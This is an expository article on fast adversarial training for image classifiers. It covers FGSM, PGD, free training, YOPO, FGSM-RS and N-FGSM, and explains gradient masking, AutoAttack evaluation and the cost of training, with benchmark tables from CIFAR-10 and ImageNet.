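# Fast Adversarial Training: Cutting the Cost of Robust Classifiers and Using Prior Knowledge to Keep Them Robust

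## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a way of training a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the network's output. During training, an attack on the current model produces altered copies of the training images, and the model learns from those copies with their correct labels. Running the attack multiplies the computation that training requires. Fast adversarial training refers to methods that use a faster attack, most often one that takes a single step. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes.

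An adversarial example is an altered copy of an input that the model gets wrong. Researchers had fooled linear spam filters this way by 2004, according to a guide to attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in neural networks that classify images, and coined the term "adversarial example".

### The perturbation budget

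*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples relative to an image x that the model classifies correctly. A second image z is an adversarial example for x if the model puts z in a different class, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is itself a valid image. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget, and it sets how large a change still counts as small.

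Nearly all work on fast adversarial training measures distance with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. The usual budget on small colour images is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides it by 255 before passing it to the network. If a pixel's red value is 120, the attack may set it anywhere from 112 to 128, or from 0.439 to 0.502 on the network's scale. A red value of 3 can go up to 11 but only down to 0, because the result must stay a valid image. Some papers round the budget to 0.031.

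The ℓ∞ norm does not limit how many values can change. A 32 by 32 pixel image in three colours has 3,072 values, and the attack may raise or lower each of them by the full 8 units.

### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that the field still uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

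Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. The loss L grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class, and 𝔼 means an average over the data.

The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss on each image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss while the perturbations stay fixed. Training alternates between the two steps on each batch.

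If the true inner maximum of the loss is low enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on that image. In practice, training doesn't compute this maximum but uses an attack to find a perturbation, whose loss may be well below it. The training loss can therefore fall either because the model has become robust or because the attack has become worse at finding high-loss perturbations, and the second causes much of the trouble with fast methods.

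The outer minimisation updates the weights as if the perturbation were fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, by which the gradient taken at an inner maximum gives a valid descent direction for the whole problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for modern networks, whose loss has kinks, or for attacks that find only approximate maxima. Even so, Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss fell steadily in their experiments.

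### FGSM: one step

The cheapest way to approximate the inner maximum is to pretend that the loss is a straight line near the image. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, one number per pixel value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Then, for a small perturbation,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i$$

The first term does not depend on δ, so only the sum matters. Under an ℓ∞ limit each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε regardless of the others, which means that each term of the sum is a separate problem. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Hence

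$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The size of each gradient entry drops out and only its sign survives.

The same argument explains why such small changes do so much damage. Suppose one unit in a network computes a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Random changes of ±8/255 to the inputs mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.017. Changes of the same size whose signs match the weights add up and move it by 0.96. The gap grows with the number of inputs, so high-dimensional inputs such as images are easy to attack.

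FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, because the loss always rises with a linear function of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With a budget of 0.25 (large, but the digits are nearly black and white), FGSM raised the error to 99%.

They also used FGSM in training, with a loss that weighted the clean image and its FGSM copy equally. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, a network trained without FGSM misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, while one trained with it misclassified 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size only reduced the error to 86.2%.

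### PGD: many small steps

A deep network's loss is not a straight line across the whole budget. The gradient at the original image may point the wrong way by the time a pixel has moved 8 units. Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient afresh after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

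The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its nearest edge. The attack is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative loss. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each value first to within ε of the original and then to the valid range.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2 units each, from a random starting point inside the budget of 8. For example, the earlier red value of 120 might start at 125. If the gradient stays positive, the first step raises it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection cuts to 128, where it stays. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the value moves back down, which cannot happen in a one-step attack.

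To test how well PGD solves the inner problem, Madry et al. restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The attacks ended in many different places, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that a model that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients. Training with FGSM instead of PGD at this budget produced networks with no robustness to PGD, a failure that later work studied as catastrophic overfitting. PGD's drawback is that every step requires a full pass through the network.

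### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the datasets

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly when nobody interferes. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a named budget, and the figure means little without those two names. PGD-20 stands for PGD with 20 steps, and so on. Four image collections supply almost all the numbers:

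- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat and truck, with 10,000 of them held back for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images per class.
- Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, 500 training images in each, at 64 by 64 pixels.
- ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels; Croce and Hein used a budget of 4/255 there.

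The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for two models trained with PGD, nine years apart. The newer one is from *FastAT Benchmark*, for which Pan and Yao (2026) retrained over twenty methods under identical conditions.

| Test | Mądry and colleagues, wide ResNet | Pan and Yao, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean) | 87.3% | 85.35% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | – |
| PGD-7 | 50.0% | – |
| PGD-10 | – | 48.35% |
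| PGD-20 | 45.8% | 46.74% |
| PGD-50 | – | 46.31% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 44.33% |

The AutoAttack figure in the older model's column comes from Croce and Hein, who measured the model's clean accuracy at 87.14%. The same wide network reached 95.2% on clean images without adversarial training, so adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by about eight points.

The accuracy in each column falls as the attack gets stronger, and running an attack cannot prove that a stronger one wouldn't lower it further. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender must show that none exists.

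### Gradient masking

PGD-20 and AutoAttack results differ by less than three points for the two models above. The gap is very large for some other models, usually because of gradient masking. A model with masked gradients looks robust because the attack can't use them to find the adversarial examples that still exist.

Rescaling a network's outputs can stop PGD from finding adversarial examples that still exist. A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 1, which gives it a probability of 0.73. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking of the classes for any input, so the model makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. But the difference is now 1,000, and the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to 1. The gradient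 of the standard cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) becomes zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to update the image, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image stays the same.

Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. Under a strong PGD variant with the cross-entropy loss it kept 79.67%, which would have been a sensational result. Under AutoAttack it kept 40.22%. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, plain PGD began to work again. (The model's authors had reported 43.17%, so they had not fooled themselves. Anyone who ran only the standard attack would have been.)

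Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They judged that PGD adversarial training did not depend on masking. Their study also describes a warning sign that is very important for fast training. If a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, something is wrong with the gradients, because the many-step attack should always do at least as well.

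### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to address badly tuned evaluations. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One of the two uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that rescaling cannot disturb, the difference of logits ratio:

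$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiply every logit by 1,000 and the factor cancels. AutoAttack runs a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.

Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, then checks whether it fits the budget. Square Attack tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so hiding gradients alone does not protect a model against it.

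Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under AutoAttack. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it is best treated as one, because a model that fails it is not robust, but a model that passes might still be vulnerable to an attack designed specifically against it.

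### Where adversarial training stands now

Adversarial training is still the standard empirical defence, meaning that the evidence for it is failed attacks rather than a proof. NIST lists it among the most promising directions, alongside randomised smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of the input and taking the most common answer) and formal verification. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) credits it with the strongest empirical robustness of any approach. Certified defences come with proofs, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), these typically cover only changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

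That last paper also gives the most critical account of adversarial training. It reports that the method protects against attacks but scales poorly to larger models, lowers clean accuracy, and does not generalize to kinds of perturbation absent from training. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 is therefore not robust to perturbations in general. PGD training also takes longer than plain FGSM training. The PGD run behind Pan and Yao's column in the table took 6,954 seconds, compared with 1,996 for FGSM on the same network for the same number of epochs.

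## Where the training time goes and how to cut it

Almost all of the computation in training a neural network goes into passes. Each pass runs a batch of images (usually 128) forward through the network to compute the loss, then works backward through the layers to compute the gradients. Ordinary training makes one pass per batch and uses the gradients to update the weights. PGD-k training makes k + 1 passes per batch, one for each attack step and one on the finished adversarial examples to update the weights. FGSM training is the case k = 1, so it makes two passes per batch.

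*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports times for ordinary and PGD training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 that fit this count. Ordinary training took 233 minutes. PGD training took 1,574 minutes with five steps and 2,713 with ten, so each extra step added about 228 minutes, nearly as long as a full run of ordinary training.

PGD training with ten steps makes 11 passes per batch and one-step training makes 2, a ratio of 5.5. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 265 minutes with PGD and 51 minutes with FGSM and a random start, a ratio of 5.2. The PGD run very probably used ten steps, because its baseline comes from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), which trains with ten steps of 2/255. The measured times also support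 this, since seven steps would give a ratio of only 4.

The measured ratio is slightly below 5.5, probably because some work doesn't depend on the attack: loading and cropping the images and updating the weights once per batch. If one pass per batch takes p minutes over the whole run and this fixed work takes f minutes, then 11p + f = 265 and 2p + f = 51, so p ≈ 23.8 and f ≈ 3.4. The fixed work takes up about 7% of the one-step run and 1% of the PGD run.

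Passes also take different amounts of time. The backward computation produces gradients for each layer's weights and inputs, but an attack step needs only the input gradients. If the forward computation and the two kinds of gradient each take about the same time, skipping the weight gradients shortens each attack pass by a third, and the ratio for ten steps drops to 4.6. Such details can change published ratios considerably.

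### "Free" adversarial training: two gradients from one pass

In PGD training, the attack passes could also supply weight gradients with little extra computation, and the final pass could also supply an image gradient, but the algorithm uses neither. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) use both in *Adversarial Training for Free!* by taking the weight gradient and the image gradient from the same pass.

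A single pass gives only one attack step, though, and one step makes a weak attack. Shafahi and colleagues therefore train on the same batch m times in a row before moving on. Each of these replays goes as follows:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to the images and run one pass, which gives the gradient $g_\theta$ with respect to the weights and the gradient $g_x$ with respect to the images.
2. Update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau g_\theta$, where τ is the learning rate.
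3. Update the perturbation: $\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(\delta + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_x),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon)$.

The perturbation δ is zero when training begins. Each later batch starts with the δ from the previous batch, even though that δ was computed for different images. Because every step has the full size ε, each pixel value in the training images can only stay at its original value or shift by ε in either direction. With ε = 8, a red value of 120 stays at 120 or moves to 112 or 128. If it is at 128 and the gradient turns negative, it goes back to 120.

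Replaying a batch eight times would make an epoch eight times as long, so Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m. A run of 200 epochs with m = 8 becomes 25 trips through the data, and each image still goes through the network 200 times. The total cost is then the same as for ordinary training, which is why they call the method "free". They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet:

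| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

The parameter m has much the same role as the number of attack steps in PGD, but raising it lowers clean accuracy instead of lengthening training. Replaying batches causes some of this drop by itself. When Shafahi and colleagues replayed batches without any attack, clean accuracy fell drastically for large m, although at m = 16 it was still above the PGD-trained model's 87.25%.

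The robustness does not seem to come from masked gradients. With m = 8, robust accuracy was still 46.19% after 100 attack steps, and it averaged 46.49% over five repeated runs when PGD-20 had 20 random restarts. On CIFAR-100, the free method with m = 8 beat PGD-7 training both on clean images (62.13% vs. 59.87%) and under PGD-20 (25.88% vs. 22.76%).

ImageNet mattered more to Shafahi and colleagues, because few groups had enough GPUs for adversarial training on it. Two earlier teams had used 53 and 128 GPUs. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four GPUs in about two days, and with m = 4 and a budget of 2/255 it kept 43.4% accuracy under PGD-100. At 4/255, however, a model trained with only two PGD steps reached 36.3% under PGD-100, compared with 31.8% for the free-trained model, and was four points more accurate on clean images. It took 10,435 minutes to train instead of 3,016.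 A free-trained ResNet-152 was almost as robust, at 36.0%, but it takes about 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50, which reduces the saving in training time over two-step PGD to roughly 30%.

Later comparisons have been less favorable to free training. In the tests by Jia and colleagues on CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 reached 42.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.68% for PGD training. The free run took 215 minutes. That is about how long eight passes per batch would take over all 110 epochs, so Jia and colleagues apparently did not divide the number of epochs by m. *SORA* (2026) runs its free baseline with m = 8 for only 10 epochs, or 80 passes per image. Training times for this method are therefore comparable only between experiments that follow the same convention.

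Researchers still use free training when they need to train robust models quickly for some other purpose. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it for all of its adversarially trained models.

### YOPO: most attack steps in the first layer only

Free training uses each pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), a method from Zhang and colleagues, instead makes most of the attack steps take much less computation than a full pass. It relies on the fact that a perturbation can affect the network only through its first layer.

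Write $f_0$ for the first layer and $J_0$ for the matrix of its derivatives, which gives the change in each of its outputs when a pixel changes. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attack needs is

$$\nabla_\delta L = J_0(x+\delta)^\top p, \qquad p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_0}$$

Here p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's outputs. Computing p takes a full pass through the network, while computing $J_0$ involves only one layer and takes little compute. YOPO-m-n therefore computes p once, holds it fixed while updating the perturbation n times using only the first layer, and repeats this process m times per batch. The full passes also give weight gradients, which YOPO sums and applies in one update at the end. YOPO-5-3 makes 15 attack updates with five full passes, whereas PGD-10 needs 11 passes to make ten updates.

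Zhang and colleagues derive this split from optimal control theory. They treat adversarial training as a game between the network and an attacker and apply Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem that sets conditions on the optimal solution layer by layer. In these conditions the perturbation appears together with the weights of the first layer and no others. The theorem does not make p constant, though. As the perturbation changes, so does the response of the later layers, and p gradually goes out of date. Their results on a wide ResNet show the price of recomputing it too rarely:

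| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

Both versions of YOPO make 15 attack updates, but the one that computes p five times is almost five points more robust than the one that computes it three times.

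YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as PGD-10. It makes 5 passes where PGD-10 makes 11, which accounts for only a factor of 2.2. The rest of the speedup presumably comes from training for fewer epochs. Zhang and colleagues expected YOPO to need fewer epochs because every full pass contributes to the weight update.

It is less clear how much the updates that use only the first layer contribute. In many networks the first layer is a plain convolution, which is linear, so $J_0$ is the same for every perturbation. With p also fixed, all n updates point in the same direction and add up to one step n times as long, clipped to the budget. In such a network, YOPO-5-3 with steps of 2/255 makes the same perturbation as five steps of 6/255. That may be adequate, since *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) cites earlier work in which fewer, larger steps did not always change robustness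 much.

With n = 1, YOPO is almost the same algorithm as free training, except that free training updates the weights at every replay, while YOPO waits until it has finished with the batch. Zhang and colleagues wait because their optimiser uses momentum, a running sum of past gradients, and they report serious overfitting if that sum builds up over several versions of the same images. Shafahi and colleagues responded with their own run on the same kind of network, using m = 10 and YOPO's larger batches, and reached 48.03% accuracy under PGD-20. The two methods are level on robustness, so YOPO's remaining advantage is speed, with about 30% less training time than free training in the table above.

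### Attacking only part of the data

Attacking only some of the images also reduces training time. If a k-step attack covers a share q of each batch and the rest stay clean, training takes an average of 1 + qk passes per image. Attacking half the images cuts PGD-10 training from 11 passes to 6, but one-step training only from 2 to 1.5, a saving of a quarter. The same formula applies if the attack runs on every image but only in a share q of the epochs.

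*Fast AdvProp* (2022) trains on a mixture of this kind, with two passes for each attacked image and one for each clean image. It also reuses the attack's gradients to update the weights, as free training does, and this caused trouble with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales its inputs by their mean and spread. During training the layer takes these statistics from the current batch, but it also keeps long-run averages of them. When the attack used the long-run averages and the weight updates used the batch statistics, training became unstable and the loss became NaN (not a number). When both used the batch statistics, training accuracy rose implausibly high, because each image's output now depended on the rest of its batch and the network could exploit this. *Fast AdvProp* solves this by shuffling the images so that the layer computes its statistics over different subsets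 in the attack and in training.

### Shorter schedules and cheaper arithmetic

Wong and colleagues made the largest reported cut in training time. Most of it came from two training techniques rather than from changes to the attack. They borrowed both techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in training networks quickly and cheaply.

A cyclic learning rate cuts the training a CIFAR-10 network needs from hundreds of epochs to tens. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues raise it linearly from zero to a maximum over the first half of training, then lower it back to zero over the second half. They set the maximum as high as possible without making the loss diverge, which was 0.2 for FGSM and PGD training but only 0.04 for free training.

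The other technique is mixed-precision arithmetic, which stores many of the numbers in 16 bits instead of the usual 32. This saves memory, and also time on GPUs with special circuits for 16-bit calculations.

They then measured how long each kind of training took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50 with ten restarts. The next table compares these times with those of the original PGD and free training code on the same hardware. Passes per image is the number of epochs multiplied by the number of passes each method makes per batch.

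| Training | Epochs | Passes per image | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,640 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free (m = 8), original code | 205 | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, new schedule | 10 | 80 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free (m = 8), new schedule | 80 | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with random start, new schedule | 15 | 30 | 25 | 6.3 |

PGD-7 training time fell from 4,966 minutes to 17.5 with the attack unchanged, a factor of 284. Running 10 epochs instead of 205 accounts for a factor of 20.5. The remaining factor of 14 is the reduction in time per epoch, which overstates the benefit of the new techniques because the original code trains a much wider network as well as using ordinary precision. Replacing PGD-7 with one-step FGSM then cut the time from 17.5 minutes to 6.3, a further factor of 2.8. FGSM is four times as fast per epoch but needed 15 epochs instead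 of 10.

The new schedule also eliminated free training's speed advantage over PGD. Free training benefits less from the cyclic learning rate, and it needed the same 80 passes per image as PGD-7 and took almost exactly as long.

The 45% target favors one-step training. It is about what Mądry and colleagues' original PGD model achieved, but PGD training can do better on the new schedule if it runs for longer. PGD-7 reached 50.69% robust accuracy after 40 epochs and 69 minutes, while one-step training at its best step size reached 46.06% after 30 epochs and 12 minutes. Wong and colleagues describe FGSM training as being as effective as PGD training, but their figures support that only against the older PGD result.

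On ImageNet they added two more techniques from the competition. They stopped applying weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) to the batch normalisation layers, and they began training on small images. The first six epochs used images resized to 160 pixels, the next six used 352 pixels, and the last three used the entire image. An epoch in the first phase took about a fifth as long as one in the last. The ResNet-50 results, under PGD-50 with ten restarts, were as follows:

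| Training | Budget | Clean | Robust | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| FGSM with random start | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

The headline comparison of 12 hours for FGSM training with 52 for free training uses mixed precision only for the FGSM run. With ordinary precision for both, the times were 14.6 and 52.2 hours, and with mixed precision for both, they were 12.1 and 38.8. The real speed-up is therefore a little over three times, and clean accuracy is 3.5 to 5 points lower. The speed-up comes from the shorter schedule, which is 15 epochs for FGSM training and 92 for free training. The attack doesn't contribute, because FGSM training makes two passes per batch and free training makes one.

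Wong and colleagues also ran free training on their ImageNet schedule, using 30 epochs to match the total compute of FGSM training. At 4/255 it reached at most 27.81% robust accuracy, 2.4 points below FGSM, and its clean accuracy was five points lower. They warn that they had not tuned the schedule for free training, so the gap may overstate the benefit of the one-step attack.

The short schedule also protects one-step adversarial training from its main weakness, which is that the network can lose its robustness if training runs too long. Jia and colleagues trained a network with random-start FGSM for 110 epochs instead of 15. Its best checkpoint had 37.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, but by the end of training its accuracy under the same attack was zero.

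## Making the attack in one gradient step

Short schedules reduce the risk that one-step training collapses, but they do not remove it. Much of the research has therefore gone into the one-step attack itself. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, write most such attacks as one formula:

$$\delta = \psi\big(\eta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big)$$

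Here η is the starting perturbation, α is the step size, and ψ either clips the result to the budget or leaves it unchanged. A method can choose all three, and can also alter the gradient before taking its sign. Most of these choices add almost no computation, because drawing random numbers and clipping take far less than a pass through the network.

Later papers copied the test used by Wong and colleagues, who train a PreAct ResNet-18 (a close variant of ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with a cyclic learning rate, then attack it with PGD-50 from ten random starts. The CIFAR-10 figures below use this test unless noted otherwise.

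### Plain FGSM

Plain FGSM starts at the original image (η = 0) and takes a step of size α = ε. This changes every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε, the maximum allowed, so only values outside the valid image range need clipping.

With ε = 8/255, Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained network classified 85.18% of clean images correctly but 0.00% under attack. This failure does not occur at smaller budgets, where de Jorge and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 67.11% (4/255) and 56.33% (6/255), one to three points below training with PGD-10. One step is therefore enough for small perturbations, and the problem is making it work for larger ones. The simplest remedy is a shorter step. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that FGSM training with a step of 4/255 does not collapse, though such an attack reaches only half of an 8/255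 budget.

### FGSM-RS: a random start

Florian Tramèr and colleagues added a random start to FGSM in 2017. Their method, R+FGSM, first moves each pixel value up or down by ε/2 at random and then takes a gradient step of ε/2. The two moves either cancel, leaving the value unchanged, or add up to ε, the maximum change allowed.

Wong and colleagues came back to the idea while asking why free training works when plain FGSM doesn't. Since free training starts from a perturbation made for the previous batch's images, they guessed that any non-zero start would do. Their method, FGSM-RS, draws the start uniformly from the whole budget:

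$$\eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon,\epsilon)^d, \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(\eta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big)$$

where d is the number of pixel values and α = 1.25ε, or 10/255 for the usual budget. With a step of 8/255, the random start raised robust accuracy from zero to 44.01%. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37%, which supports the guess. The longer step of 10/255 gave 46.06%.

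The step size has a narrow safe range. Wong and colleagues tested steps from 1/255 to 16/255 in increments of 1/255 and found that robustness rose up to 10/255, then fell to zero above 11/255. A step of 16/255 is as wide as the whole allowed range, so each value reaches an edge wherever it started, and the random start affects the result only through the gradient.

They also compared FGSM-RS with R+FGSM on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, over ten runs. R+FGSM averaged 34.58% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed. Switching only to a uniform start raised the average to 72.92%. Adding a full-sized step raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

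Because FGSM is a weak attack, training with it could cause gradient masking. Wong and colleagues checked for this on small MNIST networks with an exact verification method, which proves for each image whether an adversarial example exists. At a budget of 0.1, the method certified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-RS network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained network. It is too slow to use on CIFAR-10 networks.

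### Does the random start only delay the failure?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) argue in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the random start only raises the perturbation budget at which training fails. In their experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 and FGSM-RS up to 9/255. At 10/255, FGSM-RS also fell to 0% robust accuracy. Stopping training before the collapse preserved some robustness, but at 16/255 FGSM-RS reached only 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

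The same weakness appears at 8/255 with longer training, as in the 110-epoch run by Jia and colleagues. Pan and Yao trained FGSM-RS three times for 100 epochs and kept the best checkpoint, but its accuracy under AutoAttack still varied widely between runs, averaging 43.09% with a standard deviation of 5.33 points.

Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it adds variety, since plain FGSM only produces values at the edges of the budget, while a random start also produces values in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by changing PGD-10 training to move every perturbed value to an edge before passing it to the network. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so values in between are unnecessary when the attack takes many steps. The test is weaker evidence about one-step attacks, which might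 still benefit from variety.

Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation. Take the earlier red value of 120, and suppose the loss rises as the value rises. Plain FGSM moves it to 128, the edge of the budget. If FGSM-RS draws a start of +5, the value begins at 125, steps up by 10 to 135, and clipping brings it back to 128. If the draw is −5, the value goes from 115 to 125, which needs no clipping but is 3 units short of the edge.

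Over all possible draws, clipping affects 62.5% of the values and removes about 31% of the total step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give the resulting average squared length:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

With a random start, ε = 8 and α = 10, the expected squared change is 50.5 per pixel value. This gives the perturbation about the same length as changing every pixel value by 7.1, whereas FGSM changes each by 8. Length matters because the error of FGSM's linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length.

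If FGSM-RS helps because it shortens the perturbation, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a fixed step of 7/255 and reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for full-step FGSM, all with early stopping. Shortening the perturbation therefore accounts for nearly all of the benefit at this budget.

### N-FGSM: wider noise and no clipping

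De Jorge and colleagues found a problem with clipping that the shortening argument overlooks. When the noise and the gradient step share one budget, more of one leaves less room for the other. Their method, N-FGSM, lets the noise go beyond the budget and does not clip:

$$\eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-k,k)^d, \qquad \delta = \eta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y))$$

The default settings are k = 2ε and α = ε, so the noise added to the red value of 120 can now be anything from −16 to +16. A draw of +13 gives 133, and the gradient step raises it to 141, where it stays without clipping, 21 units from the original. Clipping would return it to 128. Clipping the value of 133 before the gradient step would also give 128, so the step would have no effect on this pixel. Averaged over all draws, clipping at this noise level would remove half of the 8-unit step.

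A draw of −13 lowers the pixel from 120 to 107, and the gradient step then raises it to 115. The pixel ends below its original value even though increasing it would raise the loss. This happens to a quarter of the pixels, and it makes little sense if δ is supposed to be the worst perturbation of the original image. De Jorge and colleagues instead treat the noise as data augmentation, like random cropping. The noisy image becomes a new training image, and the attack takes a full FGSM step from there.

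At 8/255, N-FGSM reached 48.12% robust accuracy, two points above FGSM-RS, and 44.36% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was 80.58%, 3.5 points below FGSM-RS. De Jorge and colleagues also varied the noise and the step separately. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second:

| Noise range k | Step 6/255 | Step 8/255 | Step 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 85.52% / 44.14% | 81.54% / 47.93% | 82.81% / 0.00% |
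| 8/255 | 85.03% / 44.44% | 81.57% / 48.16% | 77.32% / 49.68% |
| 16/255 | 84.49% / 44.44% | 80.58% / 48.12% | 76.49% / 49.77% |

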